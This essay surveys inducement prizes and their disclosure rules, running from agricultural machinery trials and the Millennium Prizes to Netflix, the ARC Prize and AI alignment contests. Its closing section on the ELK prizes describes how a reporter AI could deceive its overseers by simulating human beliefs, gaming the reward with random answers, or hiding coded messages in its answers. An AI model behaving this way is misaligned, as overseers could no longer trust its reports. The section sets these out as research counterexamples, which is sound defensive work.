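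The ministry got the book it paid for but could not control who used it. In August 1810, within months of publication, Peter Durand took out an English patent on a very similar process, which he said a foreigner had described to him, and tin cans followed. Publication in one country did not protect against a patent in another, so a sponsor today might also want to require an open licence.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

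Harrison and Appert are two cases out of thousands, and people remember them because they are good stories. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines a much larger record, the machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual show from 1839. Over the next hundred years, 15,032 inventions competed and 1,986 won awards. The society announced each year's prizes a year ahead, tested the machines on working farms and let inventors patent their entries.

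The society's judges published detailed reports on the machines in its journal, and inventors could inspect the larger manufacturers' entries. From 1847 the trials were closed, and the public came in only after the judges had finished. Nearly nine million people visited the shows between 1853 and 1939. From 1851 the law let inventors exhibit a machine without losing the right to patent it.

A typical cash prize covered about a third of the price of one machine, and manufacturers complained that even winners lost money. They entered anyway, because a medal was excellent advertising. Brunt and colleagues estimate that doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and adding one gold medal with 53% more. The medal estimate falls to about 22%, and could be due to chance, once they account for the cash prizes the society tended to offer alongside medals.

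In their data, twice as many cash prizes of the same average value went with about 23% more entrants, while larger prizes went with slightly fewer entrants when the number of prizes was the same. Together, these results imply that dividing the same sum into twice as many prizes would go with roughly 27% more entrants. That estimate is only suggestive, because the society chose where to offer more prizes and may have chosen categories that already drew many entrants. It agrees with what the entrants in Baja California said they preferred.

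To test whether the prizes increased invention, Brunt and colleagues counted patents in the same categories. Over the whole century they found no clear effect. They put more trust in the years from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed timetable, regardless of which technologies were booming. In those years an extra gold medal was associated with 12% to 16% more patents, and with 23% more patents that inventors valued enough to pay a £50 renewal fee. Doubling the cash raised patents by less than 1%.

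These estimates are fragile. They come from 159 combinations of category and year across ten categories of machine, and the society announced only 16 gold medals in the period the data cover. The effect on renewed patents also becomes uncertain when the analysis includes the cash prizes. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may have come from inventors delaying a machine until its category came round, or patenting it only because they were about to show it in public. The 2011 paper concludes that inventors did not simply move from other kinds of machinery, but the abstract of the journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), attributes part of the effect to such switching.

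*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), by Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, examines the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London, where juries awarded finished inventions medals but no cash. Patenting afterwards rose more in the technologies that had won prizes than in others on display. Moser and Nicholas attribute this largely to publicity, as the medals drew other inventors' attention to promising fields. Like a leaderboard, a medal discloses less than a published method, but it seems to have been enough to redirect people's work.

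The agricultural society spent more than ten times as much on testing machines as on rewarding them. It awarded about £146 in cash at an average show, while the trials cost around £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and eventually it had to hold fewer competitions. In 1877 the judges tested every machine entered for a sheaf-binding gold medal, decided that none worked well enough, and withheld the medal. An improved version of one of the machines won it the following year. The judges also used their discretion to give out 498 silver medals when the schedules had promised 205.

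The society charged non-members a fee to compete and refunded it if the judges found the invention new, whether or not it worked. The same rule would suit a contest that expects many careless entries.

### Khan's case against prizes

B. Zorina Khan, an economic historian, judges the record of prizes much less favourably. In *Prestige and Profit*, she matched several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London between 1750 and 1850 with patent records and the applicants' biographies. For much of that time, the society refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with valuable inventions therefore patented them and ignored the prizes, so the society rewarded the least marketable ones. In wider work on Britain, France and the United States, Khan argues that committees often decided awards arbitrarily and that an inventor's social standing could count for more than the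 invention.

Khan also questions whether prizes spread knowledge. In *Of Time and Space* (2014), she compared American patents with unpatented inventions shown at the American Institute's fairs in New York. If inventors learn from one another, a burst of invention in one county should be followed by more in the counties around it. Khan found strong clustering of this kind among patented inventions and much less among those competing for prizes. She suggests that they differed because the patent office recorded every patented invention in writing and let anyone consult the records.

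Different patent rules can explain the two societies' different results. The Royal Society of Arts made inventors choose between a prize and a patent, and the best ones chose the patent. The agricultural society let inventors have both, and they took part. MindsAI faced a similar choice in the 2024 ARC Prize and kept its method private. Khan's evidence suggests that this was a normal response to such a rule, and that entrants with the most valuable methods will be the most likely to stay away.

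The disagreement is sharper over how knowledge spread. Brunt and colleagues believe the agricultural shows spread technical information further than patents did. The journal reports and the crowds are good reasons to think so, but they measured entries and patents and never traced a technique from one maker to another. Khan's measure comes closer to capturing reuse, though neighbouring counties can also invent similar things because they have similar industries. Both accounts are consistent with knowledge spreading when someone had to write it down and keep it where others could find it. Patent law required this and the agricultural society did it through its judges, but a fair that displayed a machine for a week and handed out a medal left no such record.

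The charge of arbitrary judging is harder to answer from these records. The agricultural society measured the force a plough needed and the ground it covered in a given time, and established manufacturers complained that newcomers kept beating them, but few committees had anything so easy to measure.

### The Millennium Prizes and a proof nobody yet understands

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians cannot patent a theorem, and Arthur Jaffe, who inspired the contest, told Harvard Magazine that lasting fame matters much more than money to most mathematicians. His model was David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems, which carried no prize.

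The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose terms the institute's board adopted in September 2018, requires solvers to publish their solutions, normally in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide standing, rather than submit them to the institute. At least two years must then pass, during which the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute judges acceptance partly by how many independent researchers write about the solution, the quality of what they write, and the conferences that discuss it. The solution must meet these conditions before the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it in detail.

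Of all the historical rules, those of the Millennium Prizes come closest to paying for reusable knowledge itself. A winner has to convince a whole field, which won't happen unless other people can follow the work, whereas an inventor at a fair needed to convince only the judges.

The rules also let the institute divide a prize among several solvers. The institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that somebody published earlier, and it may include that person in the award. A mathematician who publishes a key step may therefore still receive part of the money if a rival finishes the proof, which weakens the usual reason for withholding partial results. That share is uncertain, because the institute decides each case in private, gives unsuccessful solvers no explanation and keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years.

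The institute has awarded one prize so far. Starting in 2002, Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online, in papers so compressed that other mathematicians spent years writing out the details, which ran to several hundred pages. *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (Naru News, 2026) recounts that the institute awarded him the prize in 2010 and that he did not accept the money. One of his objections was that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, deserved as much credit. The rules reward a solution that others have come to understand but not the work of explaining it, and the institute did not offer a share to the people who wrote the detailed explanations.

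AI has now separated these two jobs almost completely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Both proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, or about 250,000 pages. At a page a minute, a referee would need about two working years to read it.

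The Lean community certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But the proof does not yet meet the institute's conditions. Alpöge posted it on his personal website rather than as a research paper (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). The institute can relax its journal requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably right. It has no similar exception to the two-year wait, so it cannot pay anyone before December 2028 unless it changes the rules. The rules also refer to persons and don't mention AI. Forshaw quotes an interview in which Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

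In its latest statement, the *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the institute accepts that the proof has been "found and formally verified" and expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It stands by the principles behind its rules, which it describes as correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It does not announce who might receive the money.

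Some mathematicians object more strongly. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies value technical validity over clarity and understanding, and that no human can claim to understand the proof. The statement, written on 20 November, also doubts that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, which answers that doubt but not the complaint about understanding.

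A computer-checked proof with no explanation resembles a cubic solved in 1535, because anyone can confirm the result but learn little from it about solving the next problem. Alpöge's method, unlike the one used in 1535, is fully disclosed, since all 17 million lines are public. Even so, a rule that required only publication would have produced very little understanding.

### Contests without patents or products

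The evidence from the farm shows applies less strongly to alignment prizes. Gold medals drew entrants there partly because they helped sell ploughs, and alignment researchers seldom have a machine to sell. They can turn an award into a job or a grant, but a sponsor shouldn't expect medals alone to increase entries by half. Jaffe's argument about fame is more relevant, but it works best where a field already agrees which problems matter, as mathematicians did about the Riemann hypothesis, and alignment researchers agree on much less.

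The problem Khan identified remains even without patents. AI companies can still profit from an unpublished method, while academics and independent researchers mostly can't, so a prize that requires publication will attract the researchers more easily than the companies.

The requirement that someone else reproduce the result carries over best, because it never depended on a market. A sponsor could pay half the prize on publication and half when another team gets the same result. The Board of Longitude weakened its test by having the watch copied by a man who had heard Harrison explain it and had the original to work from. A stricter test would give the second team only the published paper, code and data, and forbid it to ask the winners questions. Software is easier to copy than an eighteenth-century watch, though repeating a large training run could still cost more than the prize.

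The sponsor would also have to decide how much understanding to require. Appert's customers did well with a recipe that nobody could explain. An alignment method might be useful in the same way, but an unexplained method is reliable only under the conditions in which people have tested it, and developers keep changing their models. A machine-checked proof that some training scheme is safe would be worth having even if no one could follow it, provided people understood its assumptions, but it would do little to help them design a scheme for a different kind of model. A sponsor who wants that help could offer a separate prize for the best explanation of someone else's proof. Such a prize would have paid the mathematicians who spent years making sense of Perelman's work.

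## Machine-learning competitions that made publication a condition of payment

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. From the start, the rules required the winners to explain publicly how their method worked and to license it to Netflix, though they could license it to others too. Parliament, by contrast, asked John Harrison to explain his watch only after he had spent decades building it.

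In any year when no team reached 10%, the best team could win a $50,000 progress prize on similar conditions, provided it had improved on the previous prize-winning result by at least 1%. This milestone prize paid teams to disclose their methods before the competition ended. The winners then continued competing for the $1 million prize against teams that had read their published method.

### What Netflix's entrants learned from one another

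Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Entrants had to predict nearly three million more that the company kept back. Netflix measured their accuracy by

error = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²),

which counts one large mistake more heavily than several small ones. Cinematch's error on the final test was 0.9525 stars, so a team needed 0.8572 to win.

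One of the most useful disclosures came within three months, and no rule required it. In December 2006 an entrant who called himself Simon Funk, then near the top of the leaderboard, described his method on his blog. It was a kind of matrix factorisation. In the form that other teams later used, it predicts customer u's rating of film i as

μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how generously the customer tends to rate, and b_i is how well liked the film is. The last two terms are short lists of numbers, one for the film and one for the customer. One number in the film's list might reflect how violent the film is, and the matching number in the customer's list how much that customer enjoys violence. The program multiplies each matching pair and adds up the results. It learns all the numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to decide in advance which traits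 matter.

BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, won the 2007 progress prize with an improvement of 8.43%. Their paper explained how they made the 107 sets of predictions they had blended. Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert, two engineers in Montreal who were new to the field, based several of their own models on BellKor's published ones, and their team, Pragmatic Theory, climbed close to the top. BellKor merged with an Austrian team, BigChaos, to win the 2008 prize at 9.44%. In 2009 they also brought in Pragmatic Theory, because they needed the predictions of a rival that BellKor had helped to train by publishing its methods.

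Teams merged because averaging predictions is an easy way to improve a score. If two systems have equal errors and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the error by √((1 + ρ)/2). Two systems with errors of 0.870 and a correlation of 0.98 would together reach 0.866 without any new ideas from either team. That is half the improvement a progress prize required.

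On 26 June 2009 BellKor's merged team passed the 10% improvement mark, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Many of its rivals combined into a team called The Ensemble. Both teams had an error of 0.8567 on the final test, but the merged team won the full $1 million because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

Netflix used little of the winning system. Its engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained in 2012 that the company had selected two of the 107 components in BellKor's 2007 entry, one based on matrix factorisation and the other on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. A blend of the two had an error of 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5%, which was roughly nine tenths of the improvement from all 107. Netflix adapted the two components to handle billions of ratings and put them into service. It also evaluated some methods from the final winning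 system but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

Both of those methods were first published for credit, rather than to meet the prize's publication requirement. Funk had blogged about factorisation, and researchers at the University of Toronto had presented the neural network at a conference before the first progress prize. The required papers were still valuable, because they explained how to refine these methods and allow for tastes that change over time, and people who had never entered the contest went on to use those ideas. But the last 1.6 percentage points of improvement, which took two years and several team mergers, mostly gave Netflix a better score rather than ideas others could use.

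### Rivals as reviewers in the Heritage Health Prize

The Heritage Provider Network, a Californian medical group, offered $3 million to anyone who could use insurance claims to predict accurately enough how many days patients would spend in hospital the following year. During the two-year contest, it also awarded two milestone prizes, worth between $20,000 and $60,000, on each of three dates. The winners had to publish their methods, and rivals then had 30 days to object if a paper left out something they needed to reproduce the result.

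Some entrants complained on the contest's forum that the early papers were too vague. Another unpopular rule gave the sponsor exclusive rights to winning algorithms, which made the contest less attractive to researchers who wanted to use their work elsewhere.

The vagueness is unsurprising, because the winner of the first milestone received $30,000, or 1% of the grand prize. A team with a real hope of winning $3 million had good reason to publish as little as the rules allowed. Nobody reached the required accuracy, and in 2013 the sponsor paid $500,000 to the best team, Powerdot. Its members included winners of the first milestone prizes, so they had kept the lead despite publishing in 2011, though they had also merged with some of the rivals who could have overtaken them.

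Letting rivals check the papers is a good idea that later contests have mostly ignored. Rivals know what they would need to reproduce a method and have a strong reason to read closely. They also have a reason to ask for more than they need, so a neutral party has to decide which objections are fair.

### How the ARC Prize changed its rules after MindsAI

Although the ARC Prize rewards capability rather than alignment, it is the clearest recent test of disclosure rules because its organisers have tightened them from one contest to the next.

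In 2024 MindsAI knew that it had the top score before it had to decide whether to publish. It kept its code and the details of its method private, and so gave up the $25,000 first prize. Jack Cole, who led the team, had talked publicly about the general approach, which was to give a model extra training on each puzzle's own examples. The ARChitects, the team that took first place instead, relied on the same idea.

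The organisers spent more that year on prizes for papers ($75,000) than on prizes for scores ($50,000). The competition also attracted the kind of entrant with the most to gain from secrecy. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles.

The 2025 rules required entrants to release their solutions before learning their official private scores, so teams had to decide whether to publish without knowing if they had won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy is worth $30,000 to a team and first prize is $50,000. The team would publish if it knew it had won, but if it thought it had a 50% chance, it would expect only $25,000 in prize money. It would then keep its solution secret unless the credit for publishing, or the official score, were worth another $5,000.

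The rule therefore deters some teams, but it gives the organisers the losing teams' code and prevents any team from earning an official first-place score while keeping its method secret. A team that withholds its method can still advertise its position on the public leaderboard.

The rule did not visibly drive people away. *ARC Prize 2025* reports 1,455 teams, up from 1,430 the year before. MindsAI came third with a published solution, which is encouraging, but the team might have published without the rule because Cole had joined a group that publishes its work. In the summer of 2025, Cole advised on the winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, which came from Tufa Labs, a research company that also released its code.

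Paper submissions rose from 47 to 90 in 2025, and the organisers added five runner-up prizes. The awards went to work that would not have won on score alone. According to ARC Prize, the first-placed paper described a model with only about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It solved about 8% of ARC-AGI-2, the newer, harder set of puzzles, while the highest-scoring entry solved 24%. The third-placed paper described a system that learned from each puzzle alone, with no earlier training, and solved about 4%. Both papers were useful because they showed how much a system could do with so few parameters or no earlier training.

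### Paying for code in the middle of the 2026 contest

ARC Prize's 2026 contest had separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2, a new test called ARC-AGI-3, and papers. Entrants in all three had to publish before receiving official private scores. They had to give up nearly all rights over their own code, and any code they borrowed needed a licence that allowed public sharing.

In ARC-AGI-3 an AI agent plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. For each level it completes, it earns

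(actions a typical person needs / actions the agent took)²,

with a cap of 1.15, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of the credit.

The ARC-AGI-3 track was the first in the ARC Prize with milestone prizes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* listed prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 for the best published entries on 30 June, and the same amounts on 30 September. The top final score would earn $40,000, and the first perfect score $700,000.

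For most teams these milestone prizes were generous. A team with an even chance of the $40,000 could lose at most $20,000 in expected top-score winnings by publishing, which is less than the first milestone prize. But a team that gave itself even a 5% chance of a perfect score also had $35,000 in expected winnings from the $700,000 at stake, and so had a reason not to publish.

ARC Prize awarded the June prizes to Tufa Labs, an entrant called Reki, and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, in that order. Tufa Labs' entry, the Duck, had a language model write and run short programs to explore each game. Reki and Murad both adapted a template from the organisers, and their agents chose moves directly from pictures of the game. Scores were still low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games and Reki 0.87.

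The June releases also described what had not helped. Tufa Labs found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. Murad had written a framework that generated several possible moves and chose among them, but the best run had those features switched off. A team can report such a finding in one sentence, and it could save another team weeks of work.

### How later entrants used the released code

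By the September deadline Daniel Franzen, one of the ARChitects, had published a modified version of the Duck. A third team then built on Franzen's version. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes the team's entry, which used the same model and most of the same code. The entry's nine runs averaged 29.4, and the best scored 34.38. The team also released its notebook.

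Aioanei and colleagues used the published code and 100 recorded games to test which changes help such an agent. Most of their ideas failed. When they gave the model a computed summary of the game on every turn, it completed 43, 42 and 41 levels in three runs, compared with 45 in each of two runs without summaries. A package of corrections and extra tools raised the average score on the public games from 18.84 to 19.19, a gain well within the noise. Training the model to check its theories about the rules raised the share it checked against the record from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels it completed fell from 141 to 55.

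They also found that other teams could easily mistake a useless fix for a working one. They took four games in which the agent had failed, returned each to a point before the failure, and let the agent play on ten times with nothing changed. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts, so a team that tried a fix once from such a point would see the agent succeed about half the time even if the fix did nothing.

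Intermediate disclosure should produce this kind of reusable knowledge, which here came from an entry with less than half the winner's score. The case also shows how much a later team gains from having records of play as well as code, since Aioanei and colleagues could not have diagnosed the agent's mistakes from its final score.

The ARC-AGI-2 track had no milestone prizes, so its entrants relied on work from earlier contests. NVARC, the 2025 winner, had built on the ARChitects' code, and entrants in 2026 built on NVARC's. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their puzzle solver, which uses no neural network. Alone, it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Combined with NVARC's released solution, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of about 24%. Those last two scores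 come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the actual gain may be smaller or larger than the difference between them. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), on training open models for the same puzzles, thanks NVARC for its code and trained model.

These borrowings are easy to trace because the researchers acknowledged them, and all of them involve entries well below the top. It is harder to tell how much the 2026 winners took from earlier releases. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. The entry combined a publicly available language model with OpenAI's Codex agent software, compression to fit the model on the contest's hardware, and further training on recorded play. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The same could be said of the Netflix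 winners' blend, and readers of either account would still have to work out which parts were worth copying.

### Whether the leaders held back

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the organisers announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Each came second in the track the other won. Nobody claimed the $700,000 for a perfect score. All the winning solutions are public, and anyone can run them offline.

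Tufa Labs had therefore published its code in June and still won in November. This is the best evidence so far that a leading team can disclose its work during a contest without giving up its chance of winning. But its June entry had scored 1.21, so most of its final entry's strength must have come from newer models or later work. A milestone prize can only get a team to disclose what it has at the time, and in June no team had much to lose by doing so.

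The September deadline was a harder test because it fell only about five weeks before the contest closed. At least one competitive entrant, Franzen, published then. It is unclear whether Tufa Labs or Chen had something better by that date and withheld it. Chen was not among the June winners either, but the organisers ranked only published entries for the milestone prizes, so the list of winners would omit a stronger team that had not published.

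The ARC-AGI-2 track gave its leading teams more reason to be secretive until the end. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists a first prize of $425,000, a second prize of $50,000, and a $200,000 bonus for the first team whose entry passed 85%. In Faisal's account, four teams passed 85% and shared $150,000 instead. Like splitting a final prize, sharing the bonus reduces how much a team stands to lose by disclosing its work. But this would have changed entrants' behavior only if they knew about the sharing while they were still working.

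### Separating the rules from the crowd and from better AI

| Contest | Disclosure rule | Teams | Entries | Papers | Papers per 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Publish to be paid | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | Publish before learning the private score | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | The same, plus milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 708 | 8.4 |

Papers almost doubled in 2025 while the number of teams barely changed, so more teams cannot explain the rise. The new rule might explain it, because a team that has to release its code anyway has less to lose by writing a paper about it. But people had also seen in 2024 that papers could earn more than scores, and either reason would have been enough to produce the rise.

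Most of the increase in 2026 came from more teams entering. If the number of papers had grown in proportion to the number of teams, there would have been about 524. The other 184 could be due to the rules, but they could equally be due to the prize money. The two tracks for scores offered $1.55 million of the $2 million total, which left $450,000 for papers, six times as much as in 2024. AI tools had also made papers much quicker to write. The number of papers is a poor measure of what readers learned, and someone had to judge all 708.

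Better AI probably accounts for most of the rise in scores. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score for a commercial model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). By September it was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal gives 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in December. The companies behind these models were not in the contest or bound by its publication rules, yet their scores rose over the same months as the entrants' scores. On ARC-AGI-2, commercial systems reached high scores before the entrants did, and The Decoder described that test as effectively saturated when the 2026 contest opened.

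The entrants benefited directly from this progress, because companies kept releasing better models that anyone could download. The Duck ran on Qwen 3.6 in June, and Franzen's version ran on its successor, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Banwait, whose entry scored 16.53, says this is 13.7 times the June winner's score and credits the gain to a program that describes the game board to the model. But Banwait's entry also used the newer model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the program contributed.

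A fairer comparison is between entries that used the same model. Banwait's entry, the one from Aioanei and colleagues, and Frieder's all ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and they scored 16.53, 34.38 and 75.56. The software around the model and the extra training evidently matter a great deal, so entrants had plenty of method to disclose. The entry from Aioanei and colleagues, which started from code released under the milestone rules, scored about twice as much as Banwait's, which started from a different open program that had scored at most 0.27. A sponsor would hope for this result, but two entries aren't enough to establish that the released code made the difference.

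The publication of the winning methods is the result most attributable to the rules. In 2024 the best method stayed private, and in 2026 the winning teams published theirs. But the timing of disclosure was not the only change. First prize on ARC-AGI-2 was $425,000, 17 times the $25,000 that MindsAI had turned down, and a team that refused to publish for the smaller sum might well publish for the larger one. The milestone prizes partly explain how the Duck led to Franzen's version and then to the experiments by Aioanei and colleagues, all within five months. But Tufa Labs had also published its winning code in 2025, so it might have released the Duck without being paid, though perhaps not in June.

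Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI's own software carried its reasoning from one move to the next. The contest excluded the best systems, including this one, because entries had to run offline and winners had to release everything. This fits Khan's finding that inventors with valuable secrets avoid prizes that would require them to reveal those secrets.

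Requiring publication before scoring also works only if there is a score that entrants want to know. An alignment sponsor with a trusted hidden test could copy the rule unchanged. A sponsor judging written proposals has no score to withhold, but could offer detailed comments from expert judges only to entrants who agree to publish.

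## Alignment prizes for written ideas

The AI Alignment Prize ran from November 2017 to December 2018. Entrants published a post or paper online with an idea about AI alignment, and the organisers awarded money to the ones they thought best. Because an entry counted only if the public could read it, even entrants who won nothing published their ideas during the contest.

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the forum LessWrong, ran the AI Alignment Prize with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. They had planned to award $5,000 in the first round, which drew more than 40 entries, but raised the total to $15,000 for six winners (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*). The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The organisers awarded $60,000 in total.

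### Public posts, and work that would have happened anyway

Scott Garrabrant won the first round's top prize of $5,000 for a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. The post sorted the ways this can happen into four types. Garrabrant had written about a fifth of the post and left it in a drafts folder for months, and he thought he would probably not have finished it without the prize. David Manheim then worked with him to turn it into a more formal paper, which Manheim entered in the second round.

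Public posting can bring entrants useful feedback while a contest is still running. Alexander Turner, a student who worked on alignment in his spare time, had proposed giving an AI a list of permitted side effects. Another researcher, Abram Demski, commented that such an AI might be "clingy", meaning that it would try to stop other people from changing things too. Turner spent about 13 hours solving that problem and writing up the solution, which won money in the third round. He won $7,500 in the fourth round for a different way to limit side effects.

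Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay explaining her research programme, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev found much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. In 2023 the research organisation ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the same programme.

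These are winners' own accounts of why they wrote, and other winners needed no encouragement. The top prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In the comments on the results (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), a reader saw no point in rewarding a paper that had clearly been in progress before the round opened. Christiano replied that he wanted good alignment work to earn money reliably. He also worried that if the prize paid only for work it had prompted, every winner would have to pretend to have needed it.

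Christiano's second point is hard to answer, since nobody can check what a researcher would otherwise have done. But paying for the best work, whether or not the prize prompted it, also affects who enters. One reader said that submitting no longer seemed worthwhile by the later rounds, because the winners would mostly be established people. An entrant guessed that the polish of the winning posts had discouraged about thirty people who had tried once.

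In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling. One organiser explained in the comments that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, that prestige mattered more, and that fewer entries meant less prestige. The organiser also admitted that running a project that wasn't growing was no fun. A reader objected that fewer entries gave each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should level off above zero.

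The average award per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, while the number of entries fell by three quarters. This supports the organiser's view that money was not the main attraction, although entrants could not have known how few rivals they would face.

### A single problem and a list of counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had since founded, offered prizes for work on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Center's example was an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the cameras will show next. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a picture of it, the predicted footage will look normal, even though the predictor's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The Center wanted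 a way to train a second part, the reporter, to read that internal state and truthfully answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor knows, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage has fooled the person, which is when an honest answer matters most. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, this training rewards an AI equally for telling the truth and for saying what its questioner believes is true.

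The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample the Center had listed so far. A counterexample describes a possible AI and a possible world, which need not be likely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. A proposal could earn $50,000 if it was new to the Center and either very promising or breakable only with a new idea.

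The list saved entrants from repeating known failures. Before the contest, the Center had paid four people a total of $11,000 in retroactive prizes for earlier proposals, and the list included the counterexamples to those proposals. If several people sent in similar ideas during the contest, the Center could publish the idea and its counterexample, and later entrants would have to address that counterexample. The organisers acted much like the intermediary that Akcigit and Liu proposed for reporting dead ends. Verification was easier than in their model because a careful reader can check a counterexample without running an experiment.

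Entrants could also email a rough outline to ask whether it was on track, and the Alignment Research Center invited "dumb questions" in the comments. The Center received 197 proposals and, according to its *ELK prize results*, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

### How one family of proposals failed

Many entrants started from a difference between the two reporters. If the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while a direct translator's answers change with the facts. So one could reward the reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

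A dishonest reporter can earn that reward by guessing. It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. Its answers then vary a great deal but give no information about what really happened. The Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind earned only honourable mentions.

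The next step was to reward the reporter for useful answers. A second AI would try to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from those answers, and the reporter would get a higher reward for a better reconstruction. Unlike random guesses, a truthful summary of the situation should help the second AI do this.

But the reporter could hide a code in its answers. It might choose between two phrasings with the same meaning, or use its answers to questions that people can't check. Twenty such yes-or-no questions would let it send any of about a million (2²⁰) messages. The second AI would learn the code, and the reporter would earn its reward without being truthful. The Center thought such channels were almost always available, so it again gave honourable mentions.

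Some entrants blocked the easy codes by restricting answers to a few fixed options, or by requiring them to be consistent with each other so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The Center replied that some facts would still be unconnected to anything a person could see, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions doesn't solve this, because once tampering is possible, the footage can't settle many relevant facts either, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could answer that question in whatever way best suited its code.

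The Center wasn't sure that a reporter could use such a code efficiently. It could defeat these proposals only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded them prizes. Losing entrants and outsiders can learn from this record because it shows what each proposal achieved and left open.

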